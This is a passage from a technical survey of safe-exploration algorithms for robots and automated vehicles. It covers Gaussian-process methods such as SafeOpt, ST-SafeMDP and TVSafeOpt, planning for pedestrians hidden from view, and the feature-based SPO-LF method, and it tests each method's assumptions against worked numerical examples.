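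Monitoring relaxes SafeOpt's requirement that certified settings connect to the seed, but both algorithms still assume a bounded RKHS norm and known Lipschitz constants. Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge that without smoothness nobody can infer a setting's safety before trying it. They add that discontinuous behaviour is rare in practice because it is undesirable. It may be rare in finished robots, but an algorithm searching for new safe regions deliberately tries settings that nobody would use in one.

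The safety margin can also drop abruptly as the state changes, which makes the new Lipschitz constant, L, hard to set. Suppose that, ignoring speed, a motor can bring a pole back to upright only if the pole leans less than 20°, and that the safety limit is 90°. If the backup takes over at 19.9°, the largest lean is 19.9° and the margin is 70.1°. If it takes over at 20.1°, the pole falls and there is no margin left. Below 20°, each extra degree of lean reduces the margin by one degree, so an engineer who tests only there will set L to 1.

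Suppose GoSafeOpt has recorded the backup at a lean of 15°, with a margin of 75°, and that the pole can move 2° between measurements. With L = 1, the rule lets the risky trial continue until the pole leans 88°, which is 68° past the point where the backup stops working. Accounting for the drop between 19.9° and 20.1° would require an L of at least 350, and the algorithm would then switch to the backup immediately in every trial.

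A stricter limit solves the problem, but the designer has to know that the motor cannot bring the pole back from a lean beyond 20°. If the designer sets the limit at 15° and counts every margin below −5° as −5°, the safety function declines steadily to −5° at a lean of 20° and stays there, so L = 1 is valid. With a backup recorded at 5°, the rule intervenes once the lean exceeds 13°, when the motor can still bring the pole back.

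In the GoSafe test, Baumann and colleagues switched to the backup when the guaranteed margin fell below 1. Their formula for the limits suggests that the unit is radians, which would make this reserve 57°, well over half of the pendulum's 90° margin. The reserve was their choice, and another robot would need a different one.

The robot must also react in time. GoSafe's theorem assumes continuous monitoring, and GoSafeOpt's assumes that D is known. Sukhija and colleagues write that D can be hard to estimate and suggest using a simulator or controlled trials with a safe setting. Trials with a safe setting may underestimate how fast the robot moves under a bad one. At 100 checks a second, an arm moving at 1 metre per second covers 1 cm between checks, but a collision can change a leg's speed almost instantly. Any delay before the backup takes effect also reduces the margin.

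The backup's record is useful only if the measured state includes everything that affects what happens next. A backup that worked with a full battery may be too weak when the battery is low. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest treating the battery level as a context, which would let the model account for it if the robot measures that level.

A backup controller can't help after some failures. When Solo's safe mode shuts down the motors, switching to a different set of gains has no effect. Once a legged robot is in the air, its controller can move the legs but can't push against the ground until the robot lands. Likewise, an emergency stop in reinforcement learning prevents an accident only if stopping is still safe. For Solo, a backup would have to take over before the current reaches its limit, which Marco and colleagues estimated from jumps in which the robot crashed.

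## A lunar rover and a gas compressor whose safe region changes slowly

A draining battery can make a safe setting unsafe even if nobody changes it. Moving shadows can also make a solar-powered rover's route unsafe, and wear and changing demand can make a gas compressor's settings unsafe. SafeOpt and SafeMDP never withdraw a certificate, so they can't follow such changes. The certified safe set has to be able to shrink, and returnability has to account for future conditions. A rover that drives into a sunlit valley, for example, needs a way out that will still be sunlit when it leaves.

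When safety changes over time, waiting is also risky, because the cell where the robot is waiting can become unsafe. On unchanging ground, a robot whose exploration freezes is stuck but stays safe.

### Elapsed time as a kind of distance

A *spatio-temporal kernel* gives the covariance between the safety of state s at time t and the safety of state s′ at time t′. The simplest version multiplies a kernel for distance by a kernel for elapsed time, so a reading has less influence the older it is.

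Suppose the robot takes one exact reading of 1 in a cell, the threshold is 0 and the multiplier is 2. The kernel for time is squared exponential with a lengthscale of 10 steps. The cell's lower bound is 0.15 after four steps and −0.06 after five, so by then the cell is no longer certified as safe unless the robot has taken a new reading there or nearby.

Steady readings make the model's prediction for the next time step overconfident, just as flat ground does for the next cell. After two successive readings of 1, this model predicts 0.99 for the following step, with a standard deviation of 0.014. A sudden drop to −1 would be about 140 standard deviations below the prediction.

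The Lipschitz rule now needs two constants, L_s for change per unit of distance and L_t for change per step of time. If a state's lower bound is m above the threshold, then τ steps later it still certifies every state within a distance of

(m − L_t τ)/L_s.

With a margin of 0.5 and both constants at 0.1, the safe radius starts at five cells and shrinks by one cell per step. After five steps only the cell itself is certified safe, and after six it no longer is. New readings can raise the lower bound again.

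### ST-SafeMDP

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018) adapted SafeMDP to safety that changes over time and called the result ST-SafeMDP. The robot still knows where each action leads. A cell can join the certified set for step t only if it passes the rule above when the rule is applied from a cell certified for step t − 1.

The way back is harder to define. SafeMDP looks for a path to the previous certified set, but here that set may be out of date before the robot gets there. At step t, the robot needs a move into the certified set for step t + 1, and that set depends in turn on the one for step t. Wachi and colleagues avoid this circular definition by using a conservative substitute, G. G contains the cells that the Lipschitz rule can already certify for step t + 1 from the information available at step t − 1, so the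 rule subtracts L_t twice. In the example with a margin of 0.5, the radius for the next step is four cells and the radius for G is three. The robot may enter a cell only if the cell is in G or the robot can reach G from it in one move.

This check covers a single move, whereas SafeMDP's covers a path of any length. If the robot stands on a sunlit patch that shrinks a little at every step, it may have a certified cell to move to at each step until the patch is almost gone, and then have none. The safety theorem covers only moves into the certified set, so it doesn't apply once the robot has no such move left. Wachi and colleagues claim only that the check makes getting stuck less likely.

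ST-SafeMDP also changes how the robot picks its next measurement. SafeMDP sends the robot to a distant target, but a route can become unsafe during the drive, so ST-SafeMDP chooses one move at a time. It favours neighbouring cells with a high predicted safety value as well as a wide interval, because cells with a high value are more likely to remain safe.

### Random grids and the lunar south pole

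The first test used 100 random maps of 20 by 20 cells. The model's kernel was the sum of a kernel for place, a kernel for time, and a product of the two, called the *cross term*. The cross term lets one cell become safer while another becomes less safe; without it, the model can only raise or lower the safety of the whole map together.

The second test simulated a solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole, on a square kilometre divided into 10-metre cells. A cell's safety value was its brightness in images from the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, scaled from −0.5 to 1.5, and the safety threshold was −0.25. The mission lasted about 15 days, in 200 steps of 1.8 hours.

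In the table, recall is the share of the truly safe cells that the algorithm certified.

| Method | Grids: runs with a failure, of 100 | Grids: recall | Moon: unsafe actions | Moon: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-SafeMDP | 0 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Time ignored | 36 | 0.28 | 17 | 0.21 |
| No cross term | 25 | 0.36 | 14 | 0.22 |
| Random moves | 100 | – | 47 | – |
| No safety constraint | 100 | – | 55 | – |

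Modelling time made the rover safer without shrinking the area it could certify as safe. When the model left out time, 22 per cent of the cells it certified on the grids and 28 per cent of those on the Moon were unsafe. But ST-SafeMDP, which models time, still certified less than half of the safe cells on the grids and about a quarter of those on the Moon.

The lack of failures isn't evidence for the theorem, because the constants L_s and L_t were too low. Wachi and colleagues set both to 0.1 on the grids. They drew the starting maps from a squared exponential kernel with variance 1 and lengthscale 2. If neighbouring cells are one unit apart, their values differ by more than 0.1 in about 84 per cent of cases. L_t was also too low for the roughly one-third of cells that started above 1 or below −1, because their values could change by more than 0.1 in one step. The multiplier was √2, as in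 the Mars test. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why ST-SafeMDP did well on these maps. In addition, 100 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent.

The lunar data could not contain sudden changes, because Wachi and colleagues had only five images of the region and filled in the 200 steps by linear interpolation. With about 50 steps between images, even a cell that goes from the brightest value to the darkest changes by only 0.04 per step. That is still two to four times the L_t of 0.01 they used, depending on whether L_t is per hour or per step. Real shadows can move faster. Near the pole, the Sun moves almost horizontally by about half a degree an hour, roughly its own width in the sky, so it can disappear behind a steep ridge in about an hour, less than one step of the simulation.

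Wachi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they don't consider yes/no hazards, such as cliffs and rocks, or hazards that "suddenly emerge between one step and the next". The map is centred on the rim of de Gerlache crater, but the safety function depends only on brightness, so a steep drop in full sunlight would count as safe.

### TVSafeOpt

When the optimiser can change settings freely, Berkenkamp and colleagues' version of SafeOpt can already treat time as a context, but its guarantee requires a safe seed for every moment, which an operator rarely has. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) introduced TVSafeOpt, which needs a safe seed only at the start. It replaces the single L_t with a sequence, where L(t) is the most that any setting's safety value can change between steps t and t + 1.

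TVSafeOpt uses L(t) twice. First, it widens the old confidence interval for a setting at both ends by the allowed change before intersecting it with the new one. The lower bound is therefore the larger of the GP's own lower bound and the previous lower bound minus the allowed change.

The second use is in the Lipschitz rule. With the threshold at 0, a setting x′ is certified by a previously certified setting x if

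l(x) − L_x d(x, x′) − L(t) ≥ 0,

where L_x is the constant for distance between settings. Subtracting L(t) leaves enough margin for the setting to remain safe for one more step. If no setting qualifies, the certified set is empty and the algorithm terminates. The machine still has to run at some setting or shut down, so an operator needs a fallback from outside the algorithm.

Under the usual assumptions, including a bounded RKHS norm, Li and colleagues prove that every certified setting is safe at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Their guarantee of finding a good setting is weaker, because it applies only once the problem stops changing, and only to settings the algorithm could reach while keeping a margin as large as the sum of all the L(t). If L(t) is 0.02 at every step, that margin reaches 2 after 100 steps.

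### A moving disc and three compressors

In the first experiment, the safe region was a disc of radius 1 that moved back and forth by one unit every 50 steps. Its edge moved at most 0.063 per step, and the safety value declined smoothly towards the edge. The only seed point became unsafe whenever the disc moved far enough away. SafeOpt kept certifying this point as safe, while TVSafeOpt stopped certifying it in time.

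Li and colleagues counted every unsafe setting in the certified set as a violation, whether or not the algorithm tried it. Over five runs, TVSafeOpt had 99.99 per cent fewer violations than SafeOpt and covered 21 per cent less of the safe region. They also tested ETSafeOpt, which restarts exploration from a backup when it detects a change. It had 84 per cent fewer violations than SafeOpt, but it missed some of the disc's movement because each change was small.

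The second experiment simulated a station with three gas compressors over about 80 days, using data on demand, pressure conditions and wear from an earlier thesis. The algorithm chose the gas flows through the three compressors from a grid of 216,000 combinations. Each flow had to stay between lower and upper limits that changed with the operating conditions, and the total had to meet a minimum that depended on demand. Too little flow through a compressor can cause *surge*, in which the flow becomes unstable and may reverse.

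Li and colleagues compared both algorithms with a common engineering method that approximates the limits with straight lines. The figures are averages over ten runs. *Regret* is the accumulated shortfall from the best possible performance, which here meant using as little power as possible.

| Compared with the straight-line method | SafeOpt | TVSafeOpt |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | −89.2% | −96.8% |
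| Share of safe region covered | −35.7% | −61.0% |
| Regret | +95.8% | +178.3% |

TVSafeOpt had 70 per cent fewer violations than SafeOpt, but covered 39 per cent less of the safe region and had 42 per cent more regret. Li and colleagues left ETSafeOpt out of this test because the changes kept triggering its detector until its safe set was empty.

The violations didn't fall to zero, although the theorem rules them out in most runs. One likely reason is that the experiments didn't meet its conditions. Li and colleagues write that Lipschitz constants are difficult to estimate in practice, and they describe a version that certifies a setting from its current lower bound without them. They give no values of L(t) for either experiment. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* also calls finding an upper bound on a single Lipschitz constant "not trivial", and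 TVSafeOpt needs one for distance and another for every step.

The kernel was also a poor match for sudden changes in demand. For the demand constraint, its lengthscale in time was 70 days, nearly the whole length of the study. Before any readings, the model's standard deviation for the change in this safety value from one day to the next is therefore about 0.014. If demand rose by 50 kilograms per second overnight, the value would fall by 0.17, or nearly 12 standard deviations.

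### An allowance large enough for a jump

Suppose every safe setting has a safety value of 1, and the value of one of them drops to −1 within a single step. A valid L(t) for that step is at least 2. A setting then needs a lower bound of at least 2 to be certified, but no setting has a value above 1. Because L(t) applies to every setting, the certified set is empty and TVSafeOpt terminates, even though all the other settings are still safe.

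As at the cliff, a smaller drop doesn't help, because any valid L(t) still exceeds the margin the setting had before the drop. Every setting with that margin or less therefore loses its certificate.

If the designer knows when the jump will come, as when a valve is scheduled to close, they can keep L(t) small until then. The algorithm explores normally and terminates just before the jump. If the time is unknown, L(t) must be 2 at every step, and TVSafeOpt can't start because it requires the seed's value to be at least L(0).

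Measuring more often helps with a gradual change but not with a jump. If the value falls steadily from 1 to −1 over ten seconds, L(t) can be 0.2 with one reading a second and 0.02 with ten. If the value jumps from 1 to −1, L(t) is 2 however often it is measured.

Suppose the designer sets L(t) to 0.1, and a setting has a lower bound of 0.9 just before its value drops to −1. The algorithm may try this setting before any reading could reveal the drop. Even a reading of −1 doesn't remove the certificate, because the new lower bound is the larger of the GP's bound, which is now negative, and the old bound minus 0.1. The lower bound therefore falls by only 0.1 per step, and the setting stays certified for eight steps after the drop.

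In this case, the widened old interval and the new one no longer overlap. That should almost never happen if the assumptions hold, so a designer could treat it as an alarm and stop the machine, though the alarm would come only after the first unsafe reading.

### Work since TVSafeOpt

Later work has extended these models, mostly for gradual change. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer (2025), in *Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes*, address how to choose safe measurements for learning a model of a changing system. Mandl and Kekkonen (2026), in *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration*, study a reward that drifts as a Gaussian process. They show that the multiplier can stay constant instead of growing with the length of the run, because their proof needs the intervals to be valid only round by round. This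 is enough to bound the average loss of reward, but for safety it would leave a small chance of an accident in every round, and these chances add up over a long run.

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) use a kernel that allows for rougher changes in *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems*. They consider a group of robots that tune their own controllers but share one safety value. Each robot knows only its own settings and those of its neighbours. If a robot further away changes its settings, the same known settings can suddenly give a different result. They use time as a substitute for the settings a robot can't see.

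They expect the robots to be cautious at first, explore more widely in the middle of the run and settle down at the end. Their kernel for time therefore adds a rough Matérn component (ν = 1/2) to a smooth squared exponential one, and gives the rough component the most weight halfway through. In their truck simulation, the prior standard deviation of the change from one trial to the next rises from about 0.17 at the start to 0.33 in the middle. With the smooth component alone, it would be 0.05 throughout.

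In this simulation, four trucks followed a leader driving at 30 metres per second, and each follower tuned one gain to keep a distance of 100 metres. The threshold corresponded to a collision or a very large deviation from that distance. None of the 50 two-minute trials violated the threshold, and the controllers improved. The method assumes a known bound on the RKHS norm, which Tokmak and colleagues set to 5 in this test.

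The rough component widens the intervals when the designer expects large changes, so the designer must know roughly when they will come. Tokmak and colleagues could expect them halfway through because all the robots ran the same cautious algorithm. The kernel still allows only functions that are continuous in time, so the guarantee does not cover a true jump.

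## A pedestrian who enters the vehicle's path

Adding time to the model helps only if safety changes gradually, but in traffic it often seems to change abruptly. In *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations*, Wachi, Wei and Sui (2021) write that the safety of driving "varies steeply depending on the presence or absence of other vehicles and pedestrians". They give this as a reason to abandon GP methods that measure safety only at the robot's current state. Their alternative, SPO-LF, uses sensors that reach further ahead.

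Whether safety changes abruptly depends on what the vehicle measures and whom it can see. A person walking in plain view does not necessarily violate any of the assumptions, but a person hidden behind a parked van violates the assumption about measurement noise. A map cell that switches from free to occupied violates the smoothness assumption.

### A person in plain view

In this invented example, the safety function is the distance from the vehicle to the nearest person minus 1 metre, and the threshold is 0. A visible person stands 6 metres away and can walk at up to 2 metres per second, while the vehicle drives at 3 metres per second. The margin above the threshold is 5 metres. If the two move straight towards each other, it shrinks by 5 metres per second, so it lasts at least one second.

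The function is smooth, and its constants come from physics. L is 1 for the vehicle's own movement, as with the distance to a cliff edge, and equals the person's top speed for changes over time. If the assumed top speed is correct, the certificates of ST-SafeMDP or TVSafeOpt can remain valid while the person walks. If the person can run at 5 metres per second, the margin covers only 0.6 seconds.

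The vehicle also needs room to stop. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it stops after one second and 1.5 metres, and in that second the person can walk 2 metres towards it. Together they cover 3.5 of the 5 metres between them, so the vehicle has to start braking within 0.3 seconds. A delay of 0.2 seconds before the brakes act cuts this to 0.1 seconds. Above about 3.8 metres per second, the vehicle could not stop in time even if the brakes acted immediately.

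A pedestrian can walk up to the vehicle even after it has stopped and bring the safety value below 0. No controller can prevent this, so a designer can guarantee at most that the vehicle is stationary by the time it happens.

### A person behind a parked van

Now suppose that the nearest visible person is 21 metres from the vehicle, but someone else is standing 4 metres from it, hidden behind a parked van. The sensor reports a margin of 20 metres, while the true margin is 3 metres. A tenth of a second later the hidden person has stepped out, and both the true margin and the reading are 2.5 metres.

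The reading has dropped by 17.5 metres, but the safety function has changed by only half a metre, exactly what the two speeds allow, so its Lipschitz constants are still valid. The error is in the measurement. The safety theorem assumes noise that averages zero and never exceeds a known limit, but every reading is 17 metres too high while the van blocks the view. Repeated readings only reduce the model's uncertainty around the wrong value.

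Raising the noise limit to 17 metres would cover this case, but the vehicle could then never move on an open road with a correct reading of 10 metres. It would be better for the vehicle to use the distance to the nearest visible person or to the nearest spot where somebody could stand unseen, whichever is closer. This value can't exceed the true distance to the nearest person if the sensor detects everyone in its line of sight.

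### A map cell that becomes occupied

Many robots store their surroundings as a grid in which each cell is either free or occupied. When a person walks into a cell, its value changes from free to occupied between one reading and the next, even if the sensor is perfect. As with any sudden drop in safety, if the assumed limit on change per step is large enough to cover this jump, no cell can be certified as safe, and if the limit is smaller, a cell may stay certified after it has become unsafe.

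Using the distance to the nearest occupied cell as the safety function helps here, but better sensing doesn't. The distance can be computed from the same grid and, apart from rounding, shrinks no faster than people and the vehicle approach each other. With half-metre cells, a person who moves 20 centimetres may appear to have moved 50, so the designer needs an extra half metre of margin.

That change would not have revealed the person behind the van, because the map would have shown the cells there as free or unknown. Treating the space behind the van as occupied does not stop a yes/no score from jumping. A vehicle that detects everyone and measures distance correctly can still hit someone if it brakes too late.

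### Why earlier visits say little

SafeOpt and SafeMDP learn about a place by measuring it repeatedly. This works for a slope, which stays where it is, but a pedestrian may have moved by the next measurement.

Suppose a vehicle has passed a crossing 200 times. On 196 passes the safety value there was 20 metres, and on the other four a person was on the crossing and the value was 0. The readings average 19.6 metres, with a standard deviation of 2.8. A GP that treats this scatter as measurement noise has a standard deviation of about 0.2 for the value at the crossing, so with a multiplier of 2 the lower bound is 19.2. The model certifies the crossing as safe by a wide margin, although somebody was on it in 2 per cent of passes. The interval is reasonable for the average over many passes, but the risk of an accident on any one pass depends on whether someone is on the crossing at that time.

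Adding time to the kernel removes the false confidence, but it also discards most of the information in past readings. People move several metres in a few seconds, so the lengthscale in time has to be a few seconds. Yesterday's readings therefore have no effect on the prediction.

A kernel over positions also ties the danger to a place rather than to the person. After the vehicle detects a person in one cell, the model predicts low safety around that cell, and this effect fades with distance and time. But a person walking at 1.5 metres per second is 3 metres away after two seconds. A kernel that depends only on distance and elapsed time treats all directions alike, so it can't represent which way the person is going. A model of the person's motion can represent direction because it starts from their current position and velocity. Earlier visits are still useful for estimating how often people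 appear at a crossing.

### Predicting a person's movements

The most cautious model of a pedestrian is a *reachable set*, which contains every position the person could reach within a given time. If we assume only a top speed of 2 metres per second, the set after two seconds is a disc 8 metres across. That is wide enough to block both lanes of an ordinary street, even if the person is standing on the pavement with their back to the road.

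Söderlund, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes*, use recordings of pedestrians to shrink these reachable sets. They cut the recordings into short pieces and label each by type of behaviour. For a newly detected pedestrian, they select the pieces with the same label and a similar starting position and heading, then compute the set from the velocities in those pieces. On real pedestrian data, this gave less conservative sets than the conventional method.

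The theorem guarantees that the set contains every possible movement only if the labels are correct and the recordings contain the full range of velocities. A pedestrian who breaks into a run faster than anyone in the selected recordings can leave the set. We can't tell from calm recordings how much faster a pedestrian might move, just as we can't tell from flat ground how far a cliff ahead drops.

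In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) widen their prediction of a person's motion when the person does something the model rated unlikely. Their robot was a small quadcopter in a room 3.66 metres square. For planning, they limited it to 0.25 metres per second in each direction, while the person walked at about 1 metre per second. A person in the middle of the room can reach any corner in 2.6 seconds, so a worst-case prediction, which includes every position the person could reach, would soon leave the quadcopter nowhere to go.

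They instead predict each step u from position x with probability proportional to

exp(β Q(x, u)),

where Q is higher for steps that lead more directly to the person's presumed goal. The number β is the *model confidence*. When β is large, the model expects the person to head for the goal, and when β is near zero, it considers all steps about equally likely. After each observed step, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update its belief over about ten values of β.

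For example, suppose the goal is 5 metres away and the person can stand still or take a one-metre step forwards, backwards, left or right. Fisac and colleagues' Q is minus the sum of the step's length and the distance left to the goal. A sideways step then has a probability of 20 per cent if β is 0.05, but of less than 1 in 100,000 if β is 10. If the robot considers only these two values and is 99 per cent sure of the higher one, a single sideways step lowers that to below half a per cent, and the robot immediately becomes cautious. It regains confidence slowly, because a step straight ahead is only 2.4 times as likely under the higher value. It needs about seven such steps before it again favours the confident prediction.

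Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them with a simulated quadcopter. When people walked straight to a known goal, updating β made little difference. When they walked around a coffee spill that the quadcopter didn't know about, it almost always kept a safe distance if β was updated. It stayed farther from them and arrived sooner than with β fixed at either 0.05 or 10. When people headed for an unknown goal, distances were similar, but updating saved several seconds. Fisac and colleagues also demonstrated the method on a real Crazyflie quadcopter flying around a person.

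The replayed people could not react to the quadcopter, which made the test stricter in one respect. The planner rejects a path if the chance of a collision exceeds 1 per cent at any single moment, but the chance over the whole path can be higher. With a chance of 0.9 per cent at each of five moments, the total could be as high as 4.5 per cent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that checking each moment separately is optimistic, and they rely on constant replanning to correct for it.

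The prediction also widens only after the unexpected step. When a person has walked straight for a while, the prediction becomes confident, much as it does after flat readings, and the person may first step sideways when the robot is already close. If the person is behind a van, the robot can't observe any of their steps.

### Allowing for people out of sight

To plan for a hidden person, the designer has to assume a limit on how fast they can move. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets out the formal driving rules called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), considers a car pulling out from behind a building that hides the traffic on another road. However carefully the driver edges forward, a hidden car could be approaching fast enough to make the move unsafe. If the driver can assume a limit on that car's speed, they can pull out slowly enough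 to be safe. The paper also lists a child behind a parked car among its examples of limited view.

Even with a limit on the hidden person's speed, the vehicle may have to drive very slowly. In the example with the van, suppose the vehicle must pass 1.5 metres from the nearest hidden spot, where its margin is half a metre. If a person could walk straight towards it from that spot at 2 metres per second, the vehicle can stop in time only if it drives at 0.65 metres per second or less, slower than walking pace.

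Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, derive a speed limit for passing parked vehicles, considering only frontal collisions. They find that an automated vehicle would have to drive at "dramatically reduced speeds" even without worst-case assumptions. By their reading, RSS may require less than 10 km/h near areas hidden from view, although the RSS documentation describes expecting a person behind every obstruction as too defensive.

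The result depends heavily on how fast the designer assumes a child can run. Suppose a child comes into view 1 metre from the vehicle's path, and the vehicle starts to brake 0.2 seconds later at 5 metres per second squared. The vehicle must either pass before the child reaches its path or stop short. If the child takes t seconds to reach the path, the vehicle can always do one or the other at speeds up to 2 × 5 × (t − 0.2) metres per second. This limit is 19 km/h for a child moving at 5 km/h and 6 km/h for a child moving at 10 km/h.

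Graubohm and colleagues point out that the pedestrian moves at 5 km/h in standard tests, including the Euro NCAP test with a child dummy, while even young children can run twice as fast. They argue that developers shouldn't decide on such assumptions alone, because the choice determines how much risk pedestrians bear.

This problem occurs in practice. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions involving driverless Waymo cars in 2023 and 2024. A bus, a delivery truck and an SUV had blocked the view of a car, a cyclist and a turning vehicle. The official reports assign no blame and mention only minor injuries.

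Nyberg and colleagues plan for the case in which nobody appears, but accept a plan only if the car could still stop safely if someone did. They simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill at 14 metres per second, with a stationary vehicle hidden on the other side. The visible distance shrank from 50 metres to 15. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car can stop within 15 metres only if it is travelling at about 11 metres per second (41 km/h) or less. Like Nyberg and colleagues' method, *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) pairs each exploratory trajectory with a fallback.

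A planner that ignored hidden traffic kept its speed and couldn't stop in time. Adding a safety filter, which overrides the planner when a collision is possible, prevented the crash. But the filter also triggered emergency braking when the road was empty, and the car then accelerated hard until the filter intervened again. The new planner slowed down early and stayed safe on the empty road without emergency braking. The simulation contained no pedestrians, and it assumed that the sensor perfectly detected everything in its line of sight. If the sensor missed a person in plain view, the noise problem would return, because the planner would treat the space as empty.

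*OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies the worst-case reasoning in a filter that works with any planner. The filter expands each hidden region at an assumed top speed and checks whether a prepared backup manoeuvre would keep the robot clear of the expanded region. If the planner's command would make the backup unsafe, the filter makes the smallest change that keeps it safe. Computing a command took less than 5 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 187 milliseconds for the methods that optimise whole trajectories.

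The experiment used 100 simulated scenarios for each type of robot and each number of moving obstacles, which could hide one another. With the most obstacles, a robot that steers like a simple car completed 86 per cent of its runs, and a robot that controls its acceleration, and so needs time to brake, completed 70 per cent. These were the highest success rates of any method that kept all its constraints. The remaining runs ended when the robot collided or had no permitted command.

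The theorem rules out both outcomes, so the tests can't have met all its conditions. One condition is that the robot still has a safe backup whenever a new scan changes the hidden regions. A passing obstacle can create a hidden region close to the robot, and the method doesn't ensure that the robot still has a safe backup when this happens. The software also checks the backup only at sampled moments.

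Kim and colleagues recreated a blind crossing with a wall and two small wheeled robots called TurtleBots. One robot hit the other when its filter reacted only to visible obstacles. With the new filter, it steered away from the hidden area before the other robot appeared, and it reached its goal. The guarantee covers only obstacle movements within the predicted range, so an obstacle faster than the assumed limit could still hit the robot.

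### The cost in travel time

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, measured how much time such caution adds. In the CARLA driving simulator, pedestrians stepped out from behind a parked truck at random times and crossed at 1 metre per second. The car could detect them only in the last 10 metres before the crossing.

Their controller aims to keep the probability of a safe outcome at or above a chosen target, rather than to exclude every collision. They first simulated many approaches from different positions and speeds, with a car that brakes when it detects a pedestrian, and stored the share that ended safely. As the car drives, the controller looks up this probability and, if it is below the target, changes the car's speed to raise it.

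They compared it with five other controllers. One brakes whenever the stored probability is below 1, and another always stops at the crossing. The third, OA-MPC, plans for a hidden pedestrian moving at up to 1 metre per second. The fourth, TransFuser, is a driving system trained on expert demonstrations, and the fifth holds a fixed speed. The table gives the share of 50 runs without a collision, followed by the travel time.

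| Controller | Start 180 m away at 2 m/s | Start 120 m away at 6 m/s | Start 60 m away at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 98%, 26.9 s | 98%, 23.5 s | 100%, 11.2 s |
| Brakes at any risk | 100%, 55.5 s | 98%, 31.4 s | 98%, 22.6 s |
| Always stops | 96%, 34.6 s | 96%, 28.8 s | 98%, 25.3 s |
| OA-MPC | 94%, 38.3 s | 90%, 29.2 s | 82%, 27.5 s |
| TransFuser | 53%, 33.8 s | 70%, 19.1 s | 80%, 8.3 s |
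| Fixed speed | 100%, 32.7 s | 74%, 9.3 s | 90%, 14.9 s |

In runs from 120 metres, the fixed-speed controller was 14 seconds faster than the new one but hit a pedestrian about a quarter of the time. A controller that braked at any risk was 8 seconds slower than the new one and prevented no more collisions. From 180 metres, it took twice as long as the new one.

The fixed-speed controller had no collisions from 180 metres, even though it doesn't account for hidden people. Judging by the distances and times, it averaged about 5.5 metres per second from there, compared with nearly 13 from 120 metres, so it probably avoided collisions mainly by driving slowly. OA-MPC plans for the worst case but still had collisions, which Wang and colleagues attribute to an inaccurate model of the car's motion.

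The new controller met its targets of 90 or 95 per cent in all three settings. But one collision in 50 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10 per cent, and even a rate of 2 per cent would be intolerable at a real crossing. Wang and colleagues also estimated the stored probabilities with the same pedestrian model they used in the test. On a real street, the designer would have to estimate how often people step out and how fast they move. A child running out at 10 km/h would be nearly three times as fast as anyone in the simulation.

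## A robot that senses hazards before it reaches them

The vehicles in the previous section brake for people because a designer specified people as hazards. SPO-LF, which Wachi and colleagues propose as an alternative to GPs over position, is for robots that must learn which sensor readings indicate danger. It predicts a nearby cell's safety from what the sensors detect there, not from the cell's position. Adjacent cells can therefore get very different predictions, so SPO-LF can handle a cliff between them if the sensors can tell the cliff from the floor.

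### From features to a prediction

The robot makes two kinds of observation. A *near-sighted* observation is a noisy measurement of safety and reward in the robot's own cell, together with that cell's *feature vector*, a short list of numbers such as the slope or the distance to the nearest obstacle. A *far-sighted* observation gives the feature vector of every cell within sensor range. The robot learns from near-sighted observations how features relate to safety, then uses this to predict how safe the cells ahead are.

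The model connecting the two is a *generalized linear model* (GLM),

r(s) = F(φₛᵀθ).

Here φₛ is the feature vector of cell s, scaled to a length of at most 1, and θ is a list of unknown weights, one per feature, which the robot estimates by maximum likelihood. The weighted sum φₛᵀθ is the cell's score. The *link function* F turns the score into a safety value between 0 and 1 and must be strictly increasing. It can be the identity, or the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) if safety is nearly binary.

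For a cell whose features the robot has observed, the confidence interval is

F(φₛᵀθ̂) ± β √(φₛᵀW⁻¹φₛ), with β = 3σR √ln(3/δ).

θ̂ is the estimate of the weights, W is the sum of φφᵀ over the robot's measurements, σ is the size of the noise, and R is the ratio of the link function's largest slope to its smallest. The square root is small if the robot has measured many cells with similar features, however far away they are. A GP over position is uncertain about distant places, whereas this model is uncertain about unfamiliar kinds of ground.

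Suppose a camera pointed at the row of cells gives the features (1, 0) for floor and (0, 1) for empty space. Floor has a safety value of 1 and empty space has 0. The threshold is 0.5, the noise is 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the link is the identity. After ten readings of each kind, the interval extends 0.19 above and below the estimate. The lower bound is 0.81 for every floor cell in view and −0.19 for cell 6, so the robot crosses the floor and stops at the edge. It would do the same with a finer grid or a deeper drop.

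But somebody has to supply the readings from empty space. If all the readings come from the floor, W has no inverse and the interval is undefined. Wachi and colleagues suggest giving the robot a few readings at the start or keeping it in a large safe seed until it has enough. The second option fails in this example because the seed contains only floor.

The rest of the method follows SafeMDP, including its known moves and its reachability and returnability requirements, but the robot can enter a cell only if that cell's own lower bound is at least h. Cells that have never been in sensor range have a lower bound of 0, so the robot stays out of them. By the safety theorem, every cell the robot visits is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the true safety function follows the GLM and the robot has enough varied readings. The theorem doesn't require a Lipschitz constant over positions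 or an RKHS norm bound.

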